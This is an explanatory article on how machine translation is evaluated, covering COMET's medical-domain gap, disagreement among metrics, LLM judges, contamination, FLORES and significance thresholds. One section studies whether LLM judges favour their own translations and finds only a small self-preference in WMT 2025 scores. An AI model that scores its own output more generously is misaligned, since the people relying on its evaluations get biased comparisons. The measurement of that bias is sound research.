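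Even so, a COMET model's scores agreed most closely with the linguists' judgements on medical text. Fixing the fault also took fairly little data. When the researchers retrained COMET with 1,000 medical judgements added, its tau rose from 0.287 to 0.313, and it reached 0.328 with 6,000. They tested only one new domain, and the metrics are now old. But a hospital that compares translation systems by COMET score alone may be using a metric that was never trained on medical translations.

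Metrics can also penalize correct translations of speech. In WMT's 2025 ranking, the metrics used the automatic transcript as the source text, including its errors, while human judges watched the video. A system that worked from the recording and translated what the speaker really said could lose points because its output didn't match the faulty transcript.

### One paragraph, two verdicts

If metrics measured the same thing, they would mostly agree about a given translation. Kocmi and colleagues checked this on about 370,000 paragraph translations from the 2025 round. For each source paragraph, they used each of the five metrics to sort the competing translations into ten groups from worst to best, then compared which group each translation fell into under the different metrics.

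The five metrics' highest and lowest placements were at least four groups apart for 56 per cent of the translations and at least six apart for 24 per cent. For 6 per cent they were at least eight apart, which put the same translation at or near the top on one metric and at or near the bottom on another. Large differences were most common between XCOMET-XL and Command A as a judge. Among the translations with placements more than five groups apart, XCOMET-XL gave the highest placement and Command A the lowest for about 12,400, and the reverse was true for 9,700. The organisers checked whether copied source text or output in the wrong language explained the differences, but found no consistent pattern.

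Zouhar and colleagues give an example from WMT's 2026 test set in which a speaker says, apparently of a racehorse, that he had been "travelling beautifully". Google Translate used a Czech verb for going on a journey. This translation got 86.0 from the metric, the highest of four scores, but 70 from a human judge, the lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the horse ran beautifully. The judge gave this version 90, but its metric score was the lowest, at 79.5.

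### Do LLM judges favour their own translations?

Zouhar and colleagues list self-preference, a tendency to give one's own output higher scores, among the known faults of LLM judges. It is an obvious worry about *Hy-MT3*, where the highest-scoring translator was also one of the two judges. WMT's 2025 scores allow a rough check, because GPT-4.1 and Command A were both judges and competitors. These are their average scores for English to Czech:

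| Translation by | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Command A | 82.5 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

GPT-4.1 beat Command A by 7.2 points when GPT-4.1 did the scoring and by 6.0 when Command A did. If both models favoured their own output, the two biases together add up to only about 1.2 points here. GPT-4.1 also scored Gemini higher than itself.

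The two LLM judges share a larger error. For Czech, human scores put Gemini 8 points ahead of GPT-4.1, but the LLM judges scored them almost level. The human figure is shaky because one person supplied all the scores, but the same pattern appears in Estonian, where eight professional translators put Gemini 6.6 points ahead. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Gemini was 2.8 points ahead, and with Command A it was 1.1 points behind.

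This is only one pair of judges from 2025, and self-preference may well be stronger in other models. Replacing a judge with one from another company removes the conflict of interest but may leave most of the error.

### Where automatic scores work

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics and LLM judges with the human scores from 2025. They used SPA to measure how well each one ranked whole systems. To measure how well it ranked individual translations of the same source text, they calculated the share of pairs of translations that it put in the same order as the human judge, or scored as equal when the judge did. Both figures are averages over 14 language pairs.

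| Metric | Ranking systems | Ranking single translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF (overlap of letter sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Handicapped metric that gets only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Handicapped metric that gets only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were the best at ranking systems, so they are useful to a developer who wants to know which of two quite different systems is better in general. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, found that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human system rankings more closely than older trained metrics did.

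GPT-4.1 judged single translations no better than a program that never received the source text. This may be partly because it scores in round numbers. A judge that gives 85 to many different translations can't rank them, while chrF hardly ever produces a tie. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that simple overlap metrics did so well and could not fully explain it. The texts were harder and longer than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied. The tuned systems must be part of the explanation, since COMET matched BLEU at ranking systems once those were removed.

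A judge can score individual translations badly and still rank systems well, because many of its errors cancel out when the scores are averaged. Kim and colleagues saw this with their own LLM judge when adding a consistency check changed the scores of 10 per cent of the translations but barely changed the systems' ranking. Errors that always favour the same kind of system do not cancel out, which is what happened with Shy-hunyuan-MT.

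A user with one important document needs to know whether that translation is a disaster, and here the metrics did poorly. Lavie and colleagues took translations with a human score below 10 and tested how well each metric could pick them out, using whichever cut-off worked best in hindsight. They reported the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged translations that really were disasters, and recall is the share of disasters that the metric flagged.

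| | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human judge | 98% | 86% | 78% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 84% | 74% | 39% | 15% |
| COMET (2022) | 79% | 42% | 30% | 12% |
| Handicapped metric that gets only the source | 76% | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The metric in the last row gives every translation of a text the same score, so it can't distinguish good ones from bad. It still reaches 76 per cent for Egyptian Arabic, because more than half of those translations were disasters and flagging all of them scores well. COMET's 79 per cent there is only three points higher. In the first three languages, where many of the worst scores were for the wrong language, variety or script, a second human judge found the disasters far more reliably than any metric. For Russian, the second judge did no better than the metric in the last row, because the two judges disagreed about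 which translations were disasters.

The quality of the human reference also matters. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which the reference ranked first in the human evaluation with three in which it ranked in the middle. chrF's agreement with human rankings of systems was 0.15 lower on the three pairs with poorer references. Several LLM judges, which used no reference, did better on those three pairs. Reliance on a reference is a basic obstacle to testing claims of human parity, because a metric that measures closeness to a human translation counts every improvement as a difference and so can't show that a machine has done better.

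### Can a metric be better than a human judge?

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) gave human judges the usual test for metrics, which measures how well their scores agree with those of other human judges. The best metrics often did as well as the people or better. The researchers advise against concluding that metrics have reached human level and ask whether the field can still measure progress in evaluation reliably.

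A simplified calculation shows that a metric can agree with one human judge more closely than a second judge does and still be less accurate than a small panel of judges. Suppose that each judge's score is the true quality of the translation plus a random error, and that two judges' scores correlate at 0.36, as they did for English–Russian in 2025. Each judge's correlation with true quality is then √0.36 = 0.6. If a metric correlates with one judge at 0.40, its correlation with true quality is 0.40 / 0.6 = 0.67, which is higher than a single judge's. But the average score of three such judges would correlate with true quality at about 0.79.

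The calculation also assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful. If most judges mark down free translations, a metric trained on their ratings will do the same, and the shared mistake will count as agreement. A metric that agreed perfectly with WMT's crowd workers in 2020 would also have wrongly ranked a professional translation last, so the value of matching human judges depends on how good the judges are.

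### When the test is in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can raise a model's score without improving its translation. It is hard to study in finished models because companies rarely disclose exactly what they trained on. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data from which they had removed the test sets. They then reintroduced test material in controlled ways.

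When the training data contained test sentences together with their reference translations, the larger model's BLEU score rose by up to 30 points. The inflation was about 2.5 times as large as in the smaller model. Including only the sources or only the translations inflated scores less, and less consistently.

Thirty points is more than the entire score of many systems described earlier. It is a maximum, though, and BLEU is unusually sensitive to memorised wording because it rewards exact matches. Human judges would presumably notice a smaller improvement. But the leading models have far more than 8 billion parameters, and if bigger models gain more from leaked answers, the risk may be greater than this experiment with small models suggests.

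WMT's main defence against models having trained on its test data is to use new texts. The English news, social media posts and fiction in the 2025 test set dated from February to April of that year. The exception was the Japanese fiction, which came from stories first published in 1938 and 1942. The organisers chose these stories partly because they had only recently appeared on a public-domain website. A model could have trained on the Japanese text from elsewhere, but the reference translations were new, and Kocyigit and colleagues' results suggest that training on the source alone gives a much smaller advantage than training on it with its translation.

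This protection lasts only until WMT publishes the sources, references, system outputs and human scores after each round, so a model from 2026 may have trained on the whole 2025 test. A high score on an old test set is therefore weak evidence about a new model, especially when comparing it with a model that finished training before the test came out. Comparing two methods on the same model is safer because any leaked answers would be available to both. Wu and colleagues used the 2025 set this way to choose between two methods of selecting translations.

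Keeping the answers secret would prevent this, but it would also stop outsiders from checking the references or the scoring, as they did with Microsoft's data in 2018. The Last Translation Benchmark also publishes its examples, and its creators plan to keep adding new ones.

### Test sets that are too easy, or too odd

FLORES is especially vulnerable to contamination. Meta's researchers had about 2,000 publicly available English sentences from Wikimedia sites translated into some 200 languages to build it, and for many of those languages it is the only widely used test set. Its sentences were also originally written in English, so anyone who uses it to test translation from any other language is giving the system translationese.

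Taguchi and colleagues (2025) criticise FLORES on other grounds in *Languages Still Left Behind*. They had speakers of Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani check the translations, and many fell short of the 90 per cent quality standard its creators claimed. The speakers also found many of the sentences too specialised and too closely tied to the English-speaking world. Copying names from the source was enough to earn a noticeable BLEU score. A system could therefore gain points on FLORES without being much use for reading a local notice in Jinghpaw.

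For large languages, the usual difficulty is *saturation*: the best systems score so close together, and so near the top, that the test no longer separates them. Peters and Martins' four systems, for example, almost tied on clean text but were far apart once the words had typing errors. Zouhar and colleagues give saturation as a reason for building a benchmark out of failures. Saturation on an easy test shows only that the systems are equally good at that test, not that they are equally good overall or that any of them has caught up with a professional translator.

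### How large a difference means anything?

Careless reporting makes these problems worse. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. A growing number drew their conclusions only from differences in BLEU, with no significance test or human evaluation, although researchers had by then proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better. Researchers also increasingly compared their own scores with ones copied from earlier papers, without confirming that the data and scoring matched. Such comparisons can mislead because a BLEU score changes with how the text is split into words.

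The review covers practices from before LLMs, but its main criticism still applies to any leaderboard that separates systems by a few tenths of a point. Significance testing doesn't fully resolve the problem, because with enough text, a tiny difference in a metric can be statistically significant even when people see no difference.

Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap in a metric has to be in each case. Using all pairs of systems in 14 language pairs, they fitted a curve relating the gap to the probability that the human scores differ significantly, then found the gap at which that probability reaches 80 per cent. They did the same for significance tests on the metric's own scores.

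| Metric | Gap for a significant difference in the metric | Gap for a significant difference in human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET (2022), in points out of 100 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A gain of one BLEU point would probably pass a significance test, but it would take a gain of about three points to be fairly confident that human judges would confirm the improvement. The researchers stress that these figures help interpret scores but don't replace significance tests or human evaluation. The figures also depend on the size of WMT's human evaluation, since a larger one would detect smaller differences.

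The scores are hard to interpret without such a guide. Zouhar and colleagues point out that one version of COMET scores most translations between 60 and 80 per cent, so a score of 80 does not mean that a translation is four-fifths right. Lavie and colleagues tested 12 general-purpose LLMs as judges and found that the gap needed to predict a difference in human judgements ranged from 0.4 to 6.1 points, depending on the LLM. The 0.3-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in *Hy-MT3* would be too small to predict a difference with any of these judges.
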